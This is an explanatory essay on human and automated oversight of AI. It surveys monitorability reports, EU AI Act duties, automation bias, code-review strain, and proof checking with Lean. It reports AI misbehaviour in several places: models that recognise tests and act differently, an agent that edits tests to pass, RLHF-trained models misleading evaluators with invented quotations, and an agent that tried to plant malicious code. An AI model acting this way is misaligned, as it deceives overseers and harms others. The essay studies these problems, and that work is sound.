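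People should check AI systems for now partly because people and models make different kinds of errors. A lawyer who looks up a precedent in a law library will notice that a model invented it, whereas a second model trained on similar text might miss the error. This reason depends entirely on the present state of technology. It would weaken long before AI checkers became perfect if developers could build checkers whose mistakes differed enough from those of the systems they check.

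People also know what they intended. A manager who tells an agent to clear out the old files knows which files she means, but often nobody has written that down. Gauci notes that the US standards institute found that software cannot reliably infer what users intend from records of how they use a system. Future models may get better at asking people what they intend. A perfect checker would, by definition, know everything people had intended, but sometimes they had no intention. If an airline's refund agent meets a case that nobody considered when writing the refund policy, someone at the airline has to decide what the policy should be, even with a perfect checker. That decision is closer to writing the specification than to checking for errors.

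Software can block an AI system's action faster than a person can. People usually keep the power to intervene today because they don't trust automated checkers enough to hand it over, and a perfect checker would remove that worry in most cases. But sometimes stopping a system also does harm. For example, shutting down a hospital's scheduling software over a minor error could delay operations. Somebody has to weigh one harm against the other, and many people would want that to be a person who is accountable to the patients, however accurate the software was.

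Even if an AI could check other AI systems perfectly, the law would still hold a person or company responsible for the damage those systems cause. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But the law did not require anyone at Air Canada to read the chatbot's answers before the passenger did. Legal responsibility gives a company a reason to have its systems checked, but it doesn't settle who should check them.

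"For now" applies mainly to finding errors. Even if that became fully automatic, people would still have to decide what a system is for and answer for what it does.

### Checking may become harder

AISI has warned that oversight of AI could get worse, because people and machines may both lose some of the evidence they rely on. The phrase "for now" suggests instead that oversight will improve as machines get better at checking.

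AISI's *Technical primer* (December 2026) defines the monitorability of an AI system as how well others can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. According to AISI, effective monitoring can detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies, then trigger an automatic safeguard or call in a person. AISI cautions that many of the techniques are new and that nobody understands their limits well.

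Detecting unauthorised actions, unsanctioned strategies and mistakes requires different evidence. To find an unauthorised action, such as opening a file without permission, a monitor can compare the action with a list of permissions. An unsanctioned strategy, such as passing a programming test by editing the test, may show up in the agent's written reasoning. A mistake can be harder to detect than either. If an agent enters the wrong dose in a patient's record, it has used a permitted tool for a permitted purpose, and its reasoning may show no sign of the error, so detecting it requires knowing the correct dose.

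*Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on a review of the research and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, nonprofits and universities. It concludes that current oversight depends on features of today's models that are likely to erode unless someone acts. For example, developers could replace the readable chain of thought with designs that reason entirely in the model's internal numbers, which would remove one of the best sources of evidence. Models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested and behaving differently, which makes the tests less informative. The report describes more than twenty such ways oversight could degrade.

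AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* is less alarming about the present, reporting that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems. Taylor (2026), in a personal note to readers, called current oversight "Not great, not terrible", and added that faults a model shows no awareness of are usually much harder to catch. The experts disagreed about some important points, including whether models with hidden reasoning will take over at all. The AISI report is largely a set of informed forecasts, and its probabilities cover only the period before AI research becomes fully automatic.

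In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that AISI had been tracking the relevant features in its tests of unreleased models and had found many of them weakening, some faster than it had expected.

If an agent's reasoning became unreadable, human and AI reviewers who read it would lose the same evidence, so the loss would not favour human checkers over automated ones. If anything, the risk of this loss strengthens the case for preserving that evidence while both can still use it.

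### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to build "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or score people for credit, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. It is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the Act's other requirements are met.

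Under Article 14 the people in charge must be in a position to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions and unexpected results;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

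Article 26 of the Act requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes matching faces in camera footage against a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each reviewer wrongly accepts 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 4%. But if the second reviewer just follows the first, the figure stays at 20%, and the same blurred picture may mislead even two careful reviewers. Requiring two confirmations also means that more true matches are rejected. If each reviewer independently rejects 5% of them, the pair will reject nearly 10%. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate for police,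 migration, border control and asylum work, which are among the uses where a false match could do the most harm.

These duties do not apply yet. The Act set them to start in August 2026 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force in July 2026 and moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

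Article 14 doesn't require overseers to catch any particular share of errors, so a company could follow it closely without ever finding out how many they miss. McClune complains that nobody has told companies exactly how to comply or how the rule will be enforced. She thinks many will simply give the job to current employees or rehire senior staff they let go as contractors.

### Green's objection

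Ben Green objects that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies on how public bodies use algorithms. He argued that people are unable to do what the policies ask, because they rely on bad advice and often override good advice, so requiring their oversight gives a false sense of security. It also legitimises faulty or controversial systems, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the official who has the final say. The agency and the software's vendor can then avoid blame when something goes wrong.

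In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial score that estimated how likely a defendant was to reoffend, partly because judges could disregard it. But the company that produced the score treated its method as a trade secret, so judges had little basis for deciding when to disregard it.

Green proposes replacing reliance on individual overseers with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that kind of decision and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposed would work. The public could then review and reject the plan. Green does not oppose human review where an agency can show that it works.

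Johann Laux shares Green's doubts about individual overseers but draws a different conclusion. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), he points out that democracies do not simply trust their officials, so they make them decide together, limit their terms, and subject them to public scrutiny and the courts. Laux argues that regulators could build similar safeguards into the oversight of AI.

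A defender of Article 14 could add that it is only one of the Act's requirements. Developers of high-risk systems also have to manage risks and meet standards of accuracy and security, so the overseer is not supposed to make up for a bad system. Green's alternative also applies mostly before a system is in use, so an agency that made an excellent case for an algorithm would still need someone to notice if it later went wrong.

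The strength of Green's objection depends on whether having a reviewer leads people to use systems they would otherwise reject. Suppose a reviewer catches 40% of a system's errors. If the agency would have used the system anyway, the reviewer prevents 40% of the damage. If having a reviewer persuades the agency to use the system for twice as many cases, the total damage is 20% higher than it would have been without one, because 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. Green makes a good case that this can happen in government. It is much less clear whether the objection applies to a software company, which would probably use its coding agents with or without a legal duty to oversee them.

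### More work than people can read

A more practical objection is that AI systems already produce too much for people to check. According to Inc. Russia, AISI's leaders wrote to the British prime minister in November 2026 that the average OpenAI researcher manages agents that do the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. These are largely OpenAI's own estimates. If they are right, a researcher who did nothing but check would have about ten minutes for each hour's worth of work.

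The companies no longer try to have people read everything. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI says a model reviews about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, roughly half an hour after it occurs. At Anthropic, people read about thirty summaries a week from the automated monitoring of its coding agents. AISI warns in its letter that when AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems, and that errors those systems miss could affect the next generation of models.

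Automated checkers still leave work for people, who have to follow up on the warnings. Srikumar and Nguyen compare this with computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false. A person reviewing a bank's AI agent might have to judge whether it turned down a customer for a defensible reason or a discriminatory one, which takes time and knowledge of banking.

One recommendation is to match the amount of monitoring to the risk, so that an agent that checks loan applications gets far more attention than one that summarises meetings. Anthropic has done something similar with the automated filters that screen its models' output. It runs a quick check on everything and a more intensive analysis only on the small share that looks risky, which cut the extra computation from 23% to about 1%. A company could add people as a final stage, but they would see none of the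 errors that the quick check missed unless they also read a random sample of the output it passed.

AI systems produce too much work for people to review all of it. This is less of a problem for the argument for human checking, because people are needed only where an error would be serious. How far even that checking can safely shrink depends on how good the automated checkers are. But choosing cases by risk works only if someone can tell in advance where the serious errors will occur. For example, AISI's agent tried to plant malicious code in a stranger's project during an evaluation that AISI had considered routine.

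## How many errors do human reviewers catch?

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who had studied industrial plant operators, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to people, including the rare emergencies that the machine cannot handle. People then stop doing the everyday work that would have prepared them for those emergencies. They also have to watch the machine for long stretches in which nothing goes wrong. Operators of an automated plant therefore need more training than their predecessors.

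Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person can effectively watch a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Staying attentive is harder when the machine is more reliable. If an AI system gets one case in 1,000 wrong and a reviewer reads 50 cases a day, she will see an error about once every four working weeks. On the other days, she could approve every case without reading it and nobody would notice.

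### Following the machine's advice

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it (an error of omission). Much of the early evidence comes from aviation. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false alert with an instruction to shut down an engine shut it down, although the same pilots said in interviews that they would not. In a 2005 simulation, experienced air traffic controllers had a device that warned them of conflicts between aircraft. When it failed, considerably fewer of them spotted the conflict than when they handled the traffic by hand.

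*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, summarises the best-known medical example, a 2023 study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. With each scan they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

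When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%.

The study compared good advice with bad advice but didn't test readers without advice, so part of the gap may exist because the good suggestions helped. The product was also imaginary, and its error rate was high. Frequent errors might have made readers more suspicious than they would be of a better product, so deference could be greater in practice.

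A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include unaided readings. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans, once with an AI's annotations and once without. Some of the annotations marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these falsely annotated scans as unremarkable when working alone, but only 23.3% when they saw the false annotation. The figure for moderately experienced readers fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage comes from just 30 readings, so the last result is weak evidence that experience fully protects readers, and the mammography study suggests that it does not.

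### Wrong answers that look right

In the mammography study, the researchers chose the errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examined whether training could make a model's own mistakes harder to spot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model's reward for an answer depends on how well people would rate it. A reviewer can approve a wrong answer, so a model might learn to win approval without getting better at the task.

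In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote short programs. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could count the errors the evaluators missed. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test inputs. Nobody told the evaluators whether the work came from the model before or after training. For the question task, the researchers tried one reward based on people's judgements of similar answers and another based on the general preferences of chatbot users.

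| Task and reward | Wrong answers caught before training | Wrong answers caught after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 70.4% | 52.1% |

The training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but it made their wrong answers more convincing. After the training, evaluators in the question task caught fewer than half of the wrong answers, which is worse than they would have done by tossing a coin. Evaluators who judged programs put slightly more effort into checking the trained model's work, spending a little longer on it and writing slightly more tests.

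Before training, the model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, which revealed the mistake. After training, it argued more consistently and backed wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics that evaluators found persuasive. Its faulty programs were more convoluted, so evaluators ran a few tests instead of following the logic, and some of those programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

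Part of the low catch rate comes from the time limit. The evaluators had three minutes for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read, so they had to judge the argument largely by how it sounded. Such a short limit is unrealistic for a radiologist but may be realistic for someone with a long queue of AI output to approve.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast doubt on whether ordinary training would produce the same effect. They inspected the code and found that during training the model received only the start of each passage, which in 86–88% of cases was not enough to determine the right answer. The software that assigned the rewards received none of the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but not for being true.

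Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three versions, the one with general chatbot preferences, using a newer model, Llama 3.1, and the full passages. This time the model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that it was raising its reward at the expense of correct answers. When they used the newer model with the shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance, but the model still did not raise its reward at the expense of correct answers. They did not repeat the human part of the study or rerun the other two versions. They accept that the general danger is real and has appeared in products trained on users' feedback, such as the flattering version of GPT-4o.

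This criticism affects the claim about training much more than the measurements of people. Whatever made the arguments persuasive, hurried evaluators still missed nearly half of the wrong answers to questions before the training and about two thirds after it. The rerun suggests that the risk is greatest where the people or software assigning rewards cannot check the facts either, which may be true of much of the work that people most want help supervising.

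### What happens when the work doubles

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reads and approves before the change takes effect. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of completing twice as many pull requests each within a year, with the help of AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

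The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, AI was writing about 90% of them, according to the company's own labels. The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

The share of pull requests reviewed by a person other than the author fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a reviewer's comment, which He and colleagues treat as a sign of substantive review, fell from about 39% to 21%. Throughout the period, reviewers approved around half of all pull requests without comment. Meanwhile, automated review spread from about 19% to 84% of pull requests.

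The percentages don't show how much the volume grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. The number with no human review rose about ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. The number with a written comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, so people were doing more substantive reviewing, but it covered a much smaller share of pull requests.

He and colleagues found no sign that the code suddenly got worse. The share of changes that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow a merged AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The missing human reviews may have been unlikely to catch many serious errors, or the automated reviewers may have caught them instead. But neither measure would detect a security hole or needlessly complicated code that causes no trouble for years. The company was also unusually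 well placed, with many new projects and no limit on spending for AI tools.

Studies of open-source projects suggest that review of AI-written code is uneven. Bodkin and colleagues examined pull requests at 224 organisations that develop AI software. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Among contributors running fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%, from only about 50% for the same group in early 2024, before such tools were in use.

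*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that project members closed most pull requests that people wrote with AI without any explicit review. Pull requests from people with little stake in the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, the opposite of the pattern for work written by people alone. When reviewers do engage with AI-written code, they seem to put in extra effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion for AI-written code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more comments than comparable ones, but no more rounds of revision.

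AI can also help the reviewer, but *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found no sign that this help had removed the problem of volume. None of these code studies measured a catch rate, because nobody knew how many errors the code contained.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code has traditionally asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these requests. The newsletter Resilient Cyber had earlier reported 93%, also citing Anthropic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes part of the problem to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

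A high approval rate does not by itself show that people are careless, because most requests are probably harmless. Suppose 10 requests in 1,000 are dangerous. A careful user might refuse 9 of those and another 21 harmless ones that she would rather handle differently. A careless user might refuse 30 at random, with about a one-in-four chance of stopping any of the dangerous ones. Both approve 97%. A user who refused only the 10 dangerous requests would approve 99%.

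Hyrax, a software vendor, reports on its blog that Anthropic tested how carefully people review commands by giving them ones it knew to be dangerous. The reviewers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the failure, because people who had just started still missed about five dangerous commands in six. Some commands are hard to understand even for a rested programmer, and people who expect routine requests may not look for dangerous ones. Testers may also take less care than users whose own files are at risk. Anthropic published the results to support its decision to let a classifier take over most approvals. The classifier, an automated filter, caught 89% of the same commands.

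Users respond differently when an agent presents a plan for a whole task. Hyrax reports that they reject 39% of plans, and infers that people read plans carefully but approve individual requests by reflex. Rejecting a plan may just mean that the user wanted something else, so the figure is weak evidence of how many errors people catch in plans. It does show that people will refuse an agent when asked about something they can understand and care about.

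### Losing the ability to check

Tired reviewers can recover with rest, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI and argues that working with agents also erodes the skills that checking requires. An agent's user has to pursue her own goal while judging each proposed step, remembering what the agent has already done and foreseeing what could go wrong. The agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than she can read them, so she starts taking shortcuts. The paper cites research in which experienced developers relied on an agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

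Over time, she also gets less practice at the task itself. Someone who learns a job with an agent from the start may never gain the expertise to judge the agent's work.

They add that training could make the problem worse. If a company counts each approval as evidence of success, approvals from tired users will reward confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next round of checking harder. Wen and colleagues were looking for this effect, and the rerun of their experiment suggests that it depends a good deal on what else the training rewards.

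Mitchell and colleagues doubt the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine's user can evaluate pages at her own pace, while an agent's user has to authorise actions in the middle of a plan. They also think that agents are improving too fast for people to adjust. They agree that better explanations and logs would help, but doubt that these would solve the problem, as some expect, because explanations can be wrong, people seldom read them closely, and no display can give an untrained person the knowledge to judge what it shows.

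Their position paper is based largely on research into earlier automation and chatbots. It makes a good case that current products demand more attention than people can give. Its evidence that overseeing agents causes lasting skill loss is weaker. For example, one study they cite found reduced connectivity in the brains of people who wrote essays with a language model, but this does not show that a programmer who has supervised agents for two years catches fewer bugs.

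The order in which reviewers receive information matters too. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), the Oxford and SaferAI study that applied safety analysis methods to a typical AI company, warns about reviewers who accept an agent's own account of its code. A reviewer who reads that account before judging the code is likely to check whether the code does what the account claims, and may not ask whether the agent solved the right problem.

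The researchers also describe a slower effect, Help Net Security reports. Agents write tests and documentation as well as code, and both agents and people later use these to judge what is normal. If an agent consistently leaves out leap years, its code may fail on 29 February, its tests will not include that date, and a reviewer who relies on the tests will see nothing wrong. A separate automated monitor may not help, because its warning can arrive after the company has adopted the code.

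These predictions come from a study of how companies describe their procedures. The researchers did not measure how many errors reviewers miss after reading an agent's explanation. The experiments with radiologists make the predictions plausible, because a suggested rating or a mark on a scan was enough to change people's judgement.

### Which remedies have worked

If seeing the machine's answer first biases reviewers, they could record their own judgement before seeing it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this but do not test it. They cite early evidence that users dislike designs that reduce over-reliance on AI, so users may abandon such designs even where they work.

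In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents assessed mammograms and then reassessed them after seeing an AI's output. When they changed a rating, they gave a fairly even mix of reasons. Sometimes the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and sometimes they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only how confident they were, trust in the AI was the main reason. Forming a view first evidently did not stop residents from deferring to the AI later. But it did leave two judgements on record, which a hospital could compare to count how often residents changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's output.

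Judging first also means doing much of the work twice. That may be acceptable for a scan that takes a few minutes to read, but a programmer cannot write a large program herself before reviewing the agent's version. She could instead write down what the program must do and which unusual cases it must handle before reading the agent's explanation. She would then at least have a standard that did not come from the agent.

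Research on older kinds of automation has tested several other remedies. In one study, people relied less on a machine's advice when researchers held them accountable for the accuracy of their decisions. People also stay more alert when a machine's reliability varies than when it is constant, but making a medical system less reliable for that reason would be undesirable. One training programme reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, while training in aviation helped student pilots make fewer errors of omission. Having a second crew member in the cockpit made no difference to automation bias, which gives some reason to doubt the EU's rule that two people must confirm a biometric match.

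Organisations can also plant known errors in the work and see whether reviewers catch them. This lets them measure a catch rate, which they cannot do from ordinary review records. Anthropic's test of dangerous commands relied on the same principle. Measuring one reviewer's rate precisely takes time. If a reviewer catches half of 100 planted errors, the margin of error is still about plus or minus 10 percentage points. At one planted error per working day, those 100 results would take nearly five months to collect, although a team could measure its average much sooner.

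Planted errors might also help with the problem Bainbridge described, because the reviewer who meets a real error once in four weeks would have something to find every day. Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating missed planted errors as a sign that a reviewer needs a break, a change of task or more training. They warn that an employer could use the same records to monitor staff, and that people may learn to do well on the measure without reviewing better. They offer no trial showing that planted errors help reviewers catch more real ones. Any benefit would depend on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones, since a reviewer who gets good at spotting crude planted errors may still miss the subtle ones a model makes.

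## When is checking work easier than doing it?

To check a completed sudoku, a person confirms that every row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 and that nobody has changed the printed clues. This takes a few minutes and no skill, while solving the puzzle can take an hour of false starts. Much of the hope for automated checking rests on this difference. If a solution is easier to verify than to find, a person or a weak model could supervise a system far better at the task than they are.

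Computer scientists call this difference the verification asymmetry and study it through a class of problems named NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Does this sudoku have a solution?" belongs to NP because a correctly filled grid proves that it does. "Quickly" means that the checking time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Checking a sudoku stays within that limit as the grid gets larger, but the time that known methods need to solve one can grow much faster.

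Nobody has proved that solving must be so much slower than checking, though most computer scientists believe it. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI announced in October 2026 a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how slow solving has to be. If experts confirm the result, the gap between solving and checking is narrower than most of them had assumed, but it does not disappear.

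The definition of NP guarantees short, easily checked evidence only when the answer is "yes". If a large sudoku has no solution, there may be no short way to prove it. Much of the work of checking AI systems looks more like proving that a sudoku has no solution, because the checker wants to know that nothing is wrong.

### Where the advantage disappears

One working attack proves that a program is insecure, and anyone can run it to confirm this. There is no comparably short proof that a million-line program has no security flaws. The reviewer has to consider how distant parts of the program interact and what an attacker might try. In this respect the reviewer's job is harder than the programmer's, who only had to write one version that works in ordinary use.

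A long argument can be hard to check even when each step is easy to check, because one bad step can ruin the conclusion. If a proof has 200 steps and one is wrong, a reviewer who reads ten of them at random has a 5% chance of reading the faulty one. A missing step is even harder to catch, because the reader has to notice that the conclusion depends on something the author never established.

In February 2026 OpenAI published a model's attempts at ten research problems that mathematicians had set as a test. OpenAI acknowledged in *First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of such attempts is "hard to establish without expert review". After hearing from experts, the company thought at least five of the ten had a high chance of being correct, whereas a completed sudoku can be checked with certainty.

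Questions of taste have no correct answer that a third party can verify. Someone who asks a model for a wedding speech can tell whether she likes it faster than she could write one, so checking is easier than doing for her, but a second model can only predict her reaction. Checking can also require information about intent. A checker without information about which old files a manager wanted to keep cannot confirm that an agent deleted the right ones.

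### Trusting a small kernel

Mathematicians can check some proofs without relying on human or AI judgement by using a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. AI companies mostly use one called Lean. A person or a model writes the definitions, theorem statement and proof as code, and other software fills in routine steps. Lean's kernel, a small program, then checks every step of the finished proof against a fixed list of logical rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks them.

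Because the kernel checks everything, nobody has to trust the author. A bug in the surrounding software, or an unjustified step from a model, should at worst produce a proof that the kernel rejects. Readers still have to trust the kernel, the computer it runs on and the axioms. They should also confirm that the author has not added convenient axioms or used the command "sorry", which makes Lean accept a gap for the time being. That is much less to check than every step of a 200-page argument. Proof assistants are at their best when a long argument is missing a step, which people find hard to spot.

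Readers also have to trust the statement. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, point out that Lean certifies the theorem the model wrote, which may not be the theorem the user meant. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a standard theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (on the number line, one that is closed and bounded) attains its maximum. One plausible Lean version omits the requirement that the set contain at least one point, which makes it false. Another puts the logic in the wrong order, stating only that for every point in the set there is some point where the function is at least as large. This is true of any function, because the two points can be the same. The kernel would rightly accept a proof of that version, but the proof would not show that the function attains a maximum.

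### Lost in translation

Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens when AI systems translate ordinary mathematics into Lean, using 227 statements from university textbooks. A translation counted as faithful if Lean accepted it as well-formed and two models from different companies both judged that it meant the same as the original. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced well-formed translations of 87.2% of the statements, but faithful translations of only 57.7%. Human reviewers examined the 67 well-formed translations that at least one model had rejected and confirmed that 54 were wrong.

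Most of the increase in the agent's well-formed translations came from letting it read Lean's error messages and try again, but nearly half of the additional translations did not mean what the textbook said. A system that keeps revising until a check passes may fix its mistake, but it may also end up answering a different question from the one it was given.

The newest models translate much more faithfully. GPT-5.2 judged 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to be faithful, and a further review attributed only 4 of the 54 rejections to translator errors. But models also carried out that review, and one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, was reviewing some of its own translations.

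Translation can also hide the errors that a proof assistant is supposed to expose. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged that it had mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones, so incorrect steps were about eleven times as likely to be mistranslated. In 12 cases, a student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices whose sizes did not match. Lean would not accept the faulty step, so the system silently corrected it, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning.

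In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) produced the same effect deliberately. They gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, with a bad proof that factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². The correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it produced a valid proof that used the correct factors. Lean correctly accepted that proof, but this was no evidence that the argument they had submitted was valid.

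### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, produced by a model it had not released. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that each result took on average about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. About 42% of the main results came with a complete Lean proof. Two months earlier, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI had published only ten results, each with a Lean proof.

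Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two relied on a construction that the error had also broken. OpenAI revised another 14, repairing proofs in some of them. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit with finding the problems, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with the discovery that led to the withdrawals.

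A kernel would catch a wrong sign that invalidates an argument if the proof had been translated faithfully, but more than half of the main results had no such translation. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the collection to be correct or fixable, but also expects some proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. Alex Townsend of Cornell said OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of the 30 had a Lean proof.

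For the roughly 216 main results without Lean proofs, checking may be harder than doing the work. Each result took three hours of computation to produce, but a mathematician could easily need a week to referee an unfamiliar research paper. At that rate, one expert would need more than four years to check them all. Unclear writing makes checking even slower. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

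The formalised results need less checking, but they still need some. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking the match is much quicker than refereeing a proof, because a statement may take up a page when its proof takes up hundreds, but it requires somebody who knows both the subject and Lean.

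In September, OpenAI released a written paper and a formal proof in Lean on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found that they differ. One estimate in the paper assumes control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result assumes five, which makes it weaker, and its proof is also different. They conclude that the Lean code does not show the paper to be right, but they do not claim that the paper is wrong. One of them, Anders Hansen, thinks the code contains a real solution, according to Hindustan Times, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can therefore probably rely on Lean, but someone who wants to build on a lemma in the paper still has to check it by hand.

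Even a perfect match between paper and code may not be enough, because comparing them can't reveal that both answer an easier question than the one posed. Later in October, OpenAI said that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of another famous prize problem, and gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of physicists. A blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, argues that the result is a weak form of existence that the official description of the problem specifically excludes. A later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, complains that the committee's assessments of the existence part mainly confirm that the Lean code agrees with the written claims. These posts are one critic's polemical view, but the exclusion they quote is explicit.

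### Proofs about neural networks

A proof about the model itself would be more useful than a proof about one of its answers, because it could cover inputs that nobody has tried. Researchers have proved narrow claims about small networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a tool they tested on networks for an experimental system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had five inputs and 300 units. They proved, for example, that whenever another aircraft was far away and much slower, a network's score for one piece of advice stayed within a set limit.

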